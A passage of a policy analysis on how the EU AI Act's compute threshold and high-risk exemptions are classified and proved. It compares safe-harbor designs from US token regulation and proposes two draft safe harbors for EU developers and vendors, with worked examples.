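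Apollo proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. A claim such as "this run used 0.92×10^25 operations" would suit this approach well, and an evaluator with access to the logs might check it with little extra work. But the companies that have volunteered to host evaluators are mostly well above the threshold, and a developer that hopes to stay below it has no reason to invite them in.

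Companies object mainly that embedded evaluation puts their trade secrets at risk. A developer's weights and code are its most valuable property, and every extra person with access makes theft easier. The Commission's experts must keep this material confidential and maintain security protocols, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Embedded evaluation also takes staff time that a small company may not have.

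The objection that evaluation science is underdeveloped is harder to answer. Evaluators do not agree on how much testing is enough, and Martino Lena points out that providers still partly define the criteria others use to judge them. Strict independence rules could make this worse by excluding the most experienced organisations, which gained much of their experience by working with AI companies.

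### Replacing or supplementing the threshold

Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 operations, review it twice a year and aim it at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. That supports frequent reviews and suggests not putting too much faith in any one figure.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, objects to relying on training compute, wherever the threshold is set, because a model can gain ability after training by spending more computation on each answer or by using tools. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a skill that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. Ansari would keep the threshold as a first screen and add checks on how companies run their models.

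Others would measure ability directly. One report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines many existing benchmarks into a few scores to identify high-impact capabilities. A broad set of tests would be harder for a developer to game than a single one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as AI within a year of the leaders, though it accepts that laws more often use compute, revenue or spending because they are easier to measure.

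*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone but also finds faults in the alternatives. A test based on developer size could miss small companies with influential models, like DeepSeek, and catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the single-number threshold as a departure from the Act's technologically neutral design. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes researchers as divided, partly because compute is easy to measure but may be a poor proxy for risk, while data on how people use a model may be a good proxy but is hard to get.

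Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. According to Lexis+, the Commission's list of AI Act priorities for the year began with the procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. It adopted those rules in July. It "de-prioritised" some other items, and it was unclear whether those would still follow in 2026.

### A graded scheme

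The standard of proof should change as a dispute goes on, because fining an innocent company does much more harm than asking an unnecessary question.

| Stage | Who has to show what | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Provider gives its reasons, with two compute estimates or an assessment of the exemption | Documented, but nobody approves it |
| Request for documents | Regulator names a concrete doubt | A plausible reason |
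| Urgent restriction | Regulator shows a likely breach and a serious danger | On first appearance, for a short time |
| Model just above the threshold, or a listed use with a claimed exemption | Provider shows that its product falls outside | More likely than not |
| Model far above the threshold | Provider shows that its model falls outside | Clear and convincing |
| Model below the threshold | Regulator shows equivalent capabilities or impact | More likely than not |
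| Fine for misclassification | Regulator shows intention or negligence | Clear and convincing |

Parts of this scheme already exist. The Commission can order interim measures on a "prima facie finding" of a breach, one that appears sound at first sight, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Before fining a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The largest change would be for models just above the threshold, for which the scheme drops the word "manifestly". These models are the most likely to be ordinary by now, so wrongly exempting one probably does less harm.

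The scheme would also let a regulator hold a company's refusal to produce documents against it, provided the company had a secure way to hand them over. Without that condition, the rule would punish companies for protecting legitimate secrets.

The most serious objection is that the strict rows depend on how much harm a wrongly exempted model would do, which nobody knows. If a provider far above the threshold has to give clear and convincing proof, the Commission can impose the full duties on a model that has only a 30% chance of belonging in the category, so about seven in ten such models would be there by mistake. Officials could justify this by assuming a large enough disaster, and an agency that wants more power can always assume one. Small companies would suffer most, since they can least afford the evidence needed to get out of the category.

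Legislators could limit the abuse by writing the standards of proof into the Act, so that the agency could not adjust them case by case. The companies far above the threshold are also mostly large. But legislators, too, would be guessing how much harm a missed model would cause. If that harm is about the same as the cost of supervising a harmless model, "more likely than not" would be the right standard at every stage that decides a product's status, and it would be simpler to apply.

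## Safe harbors: which designs would work

Whatever standard of proof applies, some companies will classify their products honestly and still get it wrong. A safe harbor spares such a company a legal consequence if it meets conditions set in advance. US officials and legislators have proposed several safe harbors for tokens since 2020, and the AI Act contains similar provisions.

### Peirce's three years

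In February 2020, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce proposed a way to solve a circular problem. A network becomes decentralized only when many people hold and use its tokens, but an issuer that distributed tokens widely before that point risked selling unregistered securities.

Peirce would have given the team behind a network three years from its first token sale to decentralize it. The team could have sold tokens without registering if it notified the SEC and published its source code, development plan, token supply and own holdings on a website, though fraud would have stayed illegal. Exchanges and brokers could have handled the tokens without registering to do so. If the network was decentralized or working when the three years ended, the team could have treated the token as outside the securities laws.

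In the 2020 version, the team judged whether its network had matured. Peirce's revision of April 2021 added updates every six months and an exit report. The report would have had to include either an outside lawyer's analysis of why the network was mature or an announcement that the team would register the tokens. The team would still have chosen the lawyer, as issuers did when exchanges asked for legal opinions, but buyers could have read the reasoning and seen who signed it.

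The proposal would have been weakest if a team ran out of money in the second year. There might have been nobody left to write the exit report, and buyers would have had little except a fraud claim. Neither Clayton nor Gensler brought the proposal to a vote.

### Letters from staff and the CLARITY certificate

A company can also ask SEC staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff say they would not recommend enforcement if the company does exactly what it has described. TurnKey Jet, a private-jet company, got one for a token in 2019. Its customers could spend the tokens on flights from the first day, could not move them outside the company's system, and had no prospect of selling them at a profit. The token closely resembled the store credit described in the staff framework published the same month as the letter, so the letter helped few other issuers.

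Staff later wrote letters about more ambitious projects. *SEC Issues No-Action Letters, SEC-CFTC Host Joint Roundtable* (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2025) reports one on a token offering. A no-action letter gives a company an answer before it sells anything, which no token issuer got from a lawsuit. But it does not bind the commissioners, a court or a buyer who sues, and other companies can only guess whether their facts are close enough to those in the letter.

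The CLARITY Act, which has stalled in the Senate, takes a more formal approach. Under the House version, an issuer or someone connected with a network could certify to the SEC that its blockchain is mature, which broadly means that no person or group under common control runs it. One criterion is that the issuer and its affiliates hold less than 20% of the tokens. The certification would take effect after 60 days unless the SEC objected or paused it for a longer review, and whoever filed it could challenge a rejection in court.

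The 60-day period is the most useful part of this design. It makes officials look at the claim while the facts are fresh, and it gives exchanges a date after which the answer is unlikely to change. The main risk is that an understaffed agency will let the period run out without reading the file.

### Rule 400, step by step

The SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), proposed on 18 August, would let issuers raise money without full registration, up to $5 million over four years or, with more disclosure, up to $75 million a year. It also contains a safe harbor, Rule 400, for issuers that think their token has separated from the investment contract they sold it under.

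Suppose a company sold tokens in 2022 to pay for a file-storage network, which now works. To use Rule 400, it would go through these steps:

1. It works out what it promised buyers. An issuer that had used one of the new exemptions would already have published a list of its promises. This company would have to reconstruct them from old white papers, forum posts and conference talks.
2. It concludes that it has completed, or permanently stopped, all the "essential managerial efforts" it promised, and that it does not intend to promise more. The team need not disband, because the SEC would not count work to maintain or improve a network that already functions.
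3. It files a transition report, Form TR, in the SEC's public database. The form identifies the company, the contract and the token, and contains a certification that the work is over and an analysis that a reasonable investor could follow.
4. From then on, if the certification is right, the SEC treats the registration and reporting rules as no longer applying. No official reviews the form first.

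The SEC estimates that filing costs $19,431, based on 30.6 hours of work at $635 an hour. Its estimate for an issuer that uses the larger fundraising exemption is $973,145, about 50 times as much.

The safe harbor would protect issuers less than its name suggests. The SEC could still argue later that the work was not finished, even if the issuer had made the misstatement innocently, and the proposal sets no deadline for such a challenge. The harbor would therefore protect only issuers that had in fact finished the work. Those issuers already have little to fear from the SEC, because in March the agency adopted the same view of when an investment contract ends. Rule 400 would add a public record and be more permanent than an interpretation.

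Under the proposal's offering exemptions, an issuer that made a reasonable, good-faith effort to comply would not necessarily lose its exemption over an insignificant mistake, though the SEC could still penalise the issuer. Rule 400 makes no similar allowance for an issuer that misjudges whether its work is done.

Private plaintiffs and state authorities could still argue that the token was a security. A buyer who had lost money could sue the storage company the day after it filed, and a judge would decide the question anew.

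The form also gives issuers a reason to be too optimistic about whether their work is finished. An issuer that raises money under the startup exemption must file Form TR within four years, finished or not. If it admits that work remains, it loses its protection from state registration rules, and Davis Polk's *SEC proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) notes that the admission would seem to be evidence that the investment contract still exists. If it certifies that the work is over, it avoids both problems until somebody disputes the certification. An issuer can also qualify for the harbor by permanently abandoning the project, and the SEC has asked whether to limit the harbor to issuers that kept their promises.

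### Exchanges and the fear of admitting something

Exchanges would have to decide whether to trust the form. Davis Polk points out that the facts behind the certification are internal to the issuer, which may gain the most from certifying. It also points out that the proposal gives exchanges and brokers no express right to rely on the certification. If the SEC showed two years later that the storage company had not finished, an exchange could find that it had been trading securities without a licence.

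Checking every token independently isn't realistic either. Consensys, a blockchain software company, told the SEC before the August proposal that trading interface providers could not verify and monitor the status of hundreds of thousands of assets.

Davis Polk suggests protecting people who have no connection with the issuer and who rely on its current public filings without knowing that they are materially false. The issuer would remain responsible for its own certification. The firm also thinks the SEC should use objective features to define the tokens it wants to regulate, and keep the Howey test for schemes designed to evade those rules. The argument is strong, but the firm underestimates how quickly sellers redesign products around objective features.

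The SEC itself also raised the concern that a company filing Form TR might tacitly admit that its token was once subject to an investment contract and that the company was the issuer. A company like Ripple, which says it spent more than $150 million fighting the SEC, would have little reason to make that admission. It could instead rely on the March interpretation and file nothing. If companies avoided the safe harbor because filing could hurt them, the public record would stay as incomplete as before.

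EconoTimes' *Ripple Urges SEC to Finalize Crypto Proposal With Trading Clarifications* (2026) reports that Ripple supports a final rule but wants clearer guidance for exchanges relying on the form. Chainlink, a blockchain data company, and four partners want the SEC to write the March framework on digital commodities into the rule. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants the SEC to withdraw the whole proposal because it would weaken protection for retail investors. The comment period ended on 20 October. The SEC's list of comments shows that its staff met Andreas Park, a finance professor who had commented, on 4 November. The SEC had set no date for a decision, so Rule 400 remains a proposal that nobody can use yet.

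### What the AI Act protects

The AI Act offers companies some comfort, but mostly for how they carry out their duties and not for whether they have them.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is the main example. The Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance and can take a provider's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. Only the code's safety and security chapter concerns models with systemic risk, and providers who use that chapter have already accepted that status. A developer that wrongly classifies its model as below the threshold gets no help from signing the chapters on transparency and copyright. It might also hesitate to sign the safety chapter because signing could look like a concession, the same reason token issuers may avoid Form TR.

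Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers. For high-risk systems these include risk management, data quality and human oversight. The Commission did not ask the standards bodies to cover classification, so the CV vendor cannot show that its tool is exempt by following a standard.

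Sandboxes come closer to a working safe harbor. Under Article 57, a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time under the supervision of a national authority. If it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine it for breaches of the Act, although it remains liable for any harm it causes. Suppose the CV vendor enters a sandbox and the authority wrongly advises that its tool looks exempt. The vendor should escape a fine for following that advice, but the advice does not make the tool exempt, and an authority in another country can still order the vendor to comply. Article 57 is also unclear on whether the protection continues after the vendor leaves the sandbox and sells the tool, which is when most of the harm from a mistake would occur.

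The grace period for systems launched before December 2027 helps a mistaken vendor more than any of these, though largely unintentionally, and it does not require the vendor to disclose anything.

### State laws that reward a recognised framework

Some US states protect companies that follow an established method for managing AI risk. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation. The company can do this through testing, for example, or through an internal review if it substantially complies with the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The state attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, gave a similar defence to companies that corrected their mistakes and followed the NIST framework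 or an equivalent.

These defences also depend on a company's conduct. A company that does no testing and follows no framework because it has decided the law does not cover it cannot use them if it turns out to be wrong. A company that is unsure can follow the framework anyway and argue about its status later, and it will still have a defence if it loses that argument. That is sensible for a large company, but a small one may have disputed its status because it could not afford the work.

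| Design | Entry | Public disclosure | Duration | Who is bound | How a company loses it | Can others rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, 2021 | Notice, and a plan to decentralize | Website, updates, exit report | 3 years | Everyone, on registration | Breaks a condition | Exchanges and brokers |
| No-action letter | Staff accept the described facts | The letter | While the facts hold | Nobody, strictly | Facts or staff views change | No |
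| CLARITY, House version | Certificate of maturity, 60-day wait | The certificate | No fixed end | Everyone, if it becomes law | SEC rejects it | Mostly, after the wait |
| Rule 400 | Certificate that promised work is over | Form TR with analysis | No fixed end | SEC only | Certificate proves wrong | No express right |
| AI Act sandbox | Authority admits the project | Final report, if both sides agree | Agreed period | Authorities, on fines | Departs from plan or guidance | No |
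| Texas defence | Finds its own violation | None | Case by case | Texas courts | Fails to meet the conditions | No |

### Two drafts for Europe

A useful safe harbor for the AI Act would protect companies that misclassify their systems, since those that classify them correctly need it less. An authority should still be able to correct the classification. The company would then have to comply from a fixed date, but would not be punished for its earlier noncompliance.

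The two drafts below are for the developer with 4,000 chips and for a vendor that claims the Article 6(3) exemption. Both are voluntary.

| Term | Developer near the compute threshold | Vendor claiming the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Best estimate between 0.77×10^25 and 10^25 operations | Listed use, but no score, ranking or recommendation about a person |
| Filing | Two compute estimates, the reasons for any gap, and a responsible officer's name | Full written assessment, sample outputs and sales material |
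| Public entry | Model name and "declared below the threshold" | Summary of the reasons for the exemption |
| Duration | 12 months, or until further training | 2 years, or until the product changes |
| Who is bound | The Commission | The AI Office and every national authority |
| If the company was wrong | No fine, and duties start 3 months after the decision | No fine, and 6 months to comply |
| How a company loses it | Omits a run, loses the logs or misleads officials | Hides a feature or sells the tool for other uses |
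| Who else can rely on it | Companies that build on the model | Employers that use the tool as instructed |

The lower compute limit comes from the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows. If a developer estimates 0.77×10^25, the true figure could be as high as the 10^25 threshold. Developers with lower estimates would be under the threshold even at the full margin, so they don't need the harbor. Developers above the threshold have to notify.

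The vendor's safe harbor excludes scores and rankings because the profiling rule already makes their status fairly clear. It covers products whose status is open to reasonable disagreement, such as the lorry-licence filter. The public summary would restore the information that the Omnibus removed from the database.

Officials could introduce part of this without new legislation, because the Commission has discretion over fines and the EU courts generally hold it to its published fining policies. The Commission cannot change when the duties begin, because that follows from the Act, so the three-month and six-month periods would need an amendment, as would a promise binding on all 27 countries. Legislators should also treat each filing as the answer to a formal request for information, because the Act's fines for misleading officials apply to such answers and might not cover a voluntary statement.

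### How three developers would fare

The honest developer files both of its estimates, 0.92×10^25 and 1.08×10^25, and attributes the gap to repeated work. If its logs support this, the model stays below the threshold. If they do not, officials count the repeated work too, and the developer has three months to start meeting the duties, whereas under the present rules it would already have been in breach without knowing.

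A careless developer reports 0.85×10^25 but forgets the 0.35×10^25 it used to generate private training data. The true total is 1.2×10^25, which is 41% above the estimate and outside the margin. The developer loses the safe harbor, and the Commission can fine it for negligence. If it finds the mistake and corrects the filing before officials ask, it should keep the protection. That would give it a reason to recheck its figures after release, which it now has little incentive to do.

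A developer might try to evade the rules by splitting a training run of 1.8×10^25 operations between two cloud companies and reporting only half, which is below the threshold. If officials find the invoice for the other half, the filing, signed by a named officer, is strong evidence of intent. A developer that understood this would probably not file at all, which would leave it in the same position as today. The safe harbor would not catch that developer directly, but if most honest developers near the threshold have filed, a strong model from a company that has not filed is a good place for the AI Office to start investigating.

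### How three vendors would fare

The honest vendor, which sells the lorry-licence filter, files its assessment. Fourteen months later, the Danish authority concludes that the tool is high-risk because it hides unlicensed applicants from the recruiter. The vendor has six months to comply or go back to showing the recruiter every applicant, and neither it nor its customers pay a fine. Applicants can still sue for discrimination, and they can demand explanations once the tool counts as high-risk, because a deal between a vendor and a regulator should not reduce the rights of people outside it.

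A careless vendor sells a tool that copies CVs into a table. A later update adds a button that sorts applicants by relevance, and nobody tells the legal department. Safe-harbor protection ends on the day of the update, and the vendor is liable for what it sells afterwards. An employer that uses the button to choose whom to interview should also lose its protection then, because it can see that the software is ranking people.

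The evasive vendor describes its CV-ranking tool as "organising job applications". At present it could register the tool under that description in the EU database and wait. To enter the safe harbor, it would have to send sample outputs, which show a score beside each name. It could doctor the samples, but an employer's screenshots would expose this and help an authority prove circumvention.

The vendor could also stay out and claim the exemption in the ordinary way, but it would then face pressure from customers. A large employer's lawyers would prefer a product whose registration protects the employer, and would ask why this vendor had not applied. Rule 400 creates no such pressure, because an exchange gets no protection from choosing a token whose issuer has filed.

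### The objection that harbors reward evasion

Critics can fairly say that any safe harbor reduces the consequences of misclassification. Companies would try to qualify for it, produce polished paperwork and benefit from the lighter category until someone checked. Part of Public Citizen's complaint about the SEC's proposal is similar.

A rough calculation shows when the objection is right. Suppose a model that belongs above the threshold would, if unsupervised, do €45 million of harm spread evenly over three years. If its developer files under a safe harbor, officials take six months to check the filing and the developer gets three more to comply, so the harm is about €11 million. If the developer stays silent and the AI Office catches one silent developer in ten at the outset, the expected harm is about €40 million. Each developer that files instead of staying silent therefore prevents roughly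 €29 million of harm.

The harbor will also lead some cautious developers to file for it instead of notifying the Commission and complying at once, and each developer that switches adds €11 million of harm. On these invented figures, the harbor is worth having if it brings in at least one silent developer for every two or three cautious ones that switch.

The result depends a lot on whether officials check the filings. If they check only a quarter of them, a silent developer that comes forward saves about €4 million, while a cautious one that switches costs about €37 million. In that case the objection is correct, and the harbor mostly lets developers postpone their duties. The AI Office should not open one until it can check every filing, which may be possible for the few developers within 30% of the threshold.

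Far more companies sell software with a listed use than train large models, so national authorities could not check every vendor's filing. The vendor's harbor therefore relies on a narrow entry condition and on published reasons that customers and competitors can challenge. This harbor is the riskier of the two drafts, and a country with an understaffed authority would do better to try it first on recruitment software alone.
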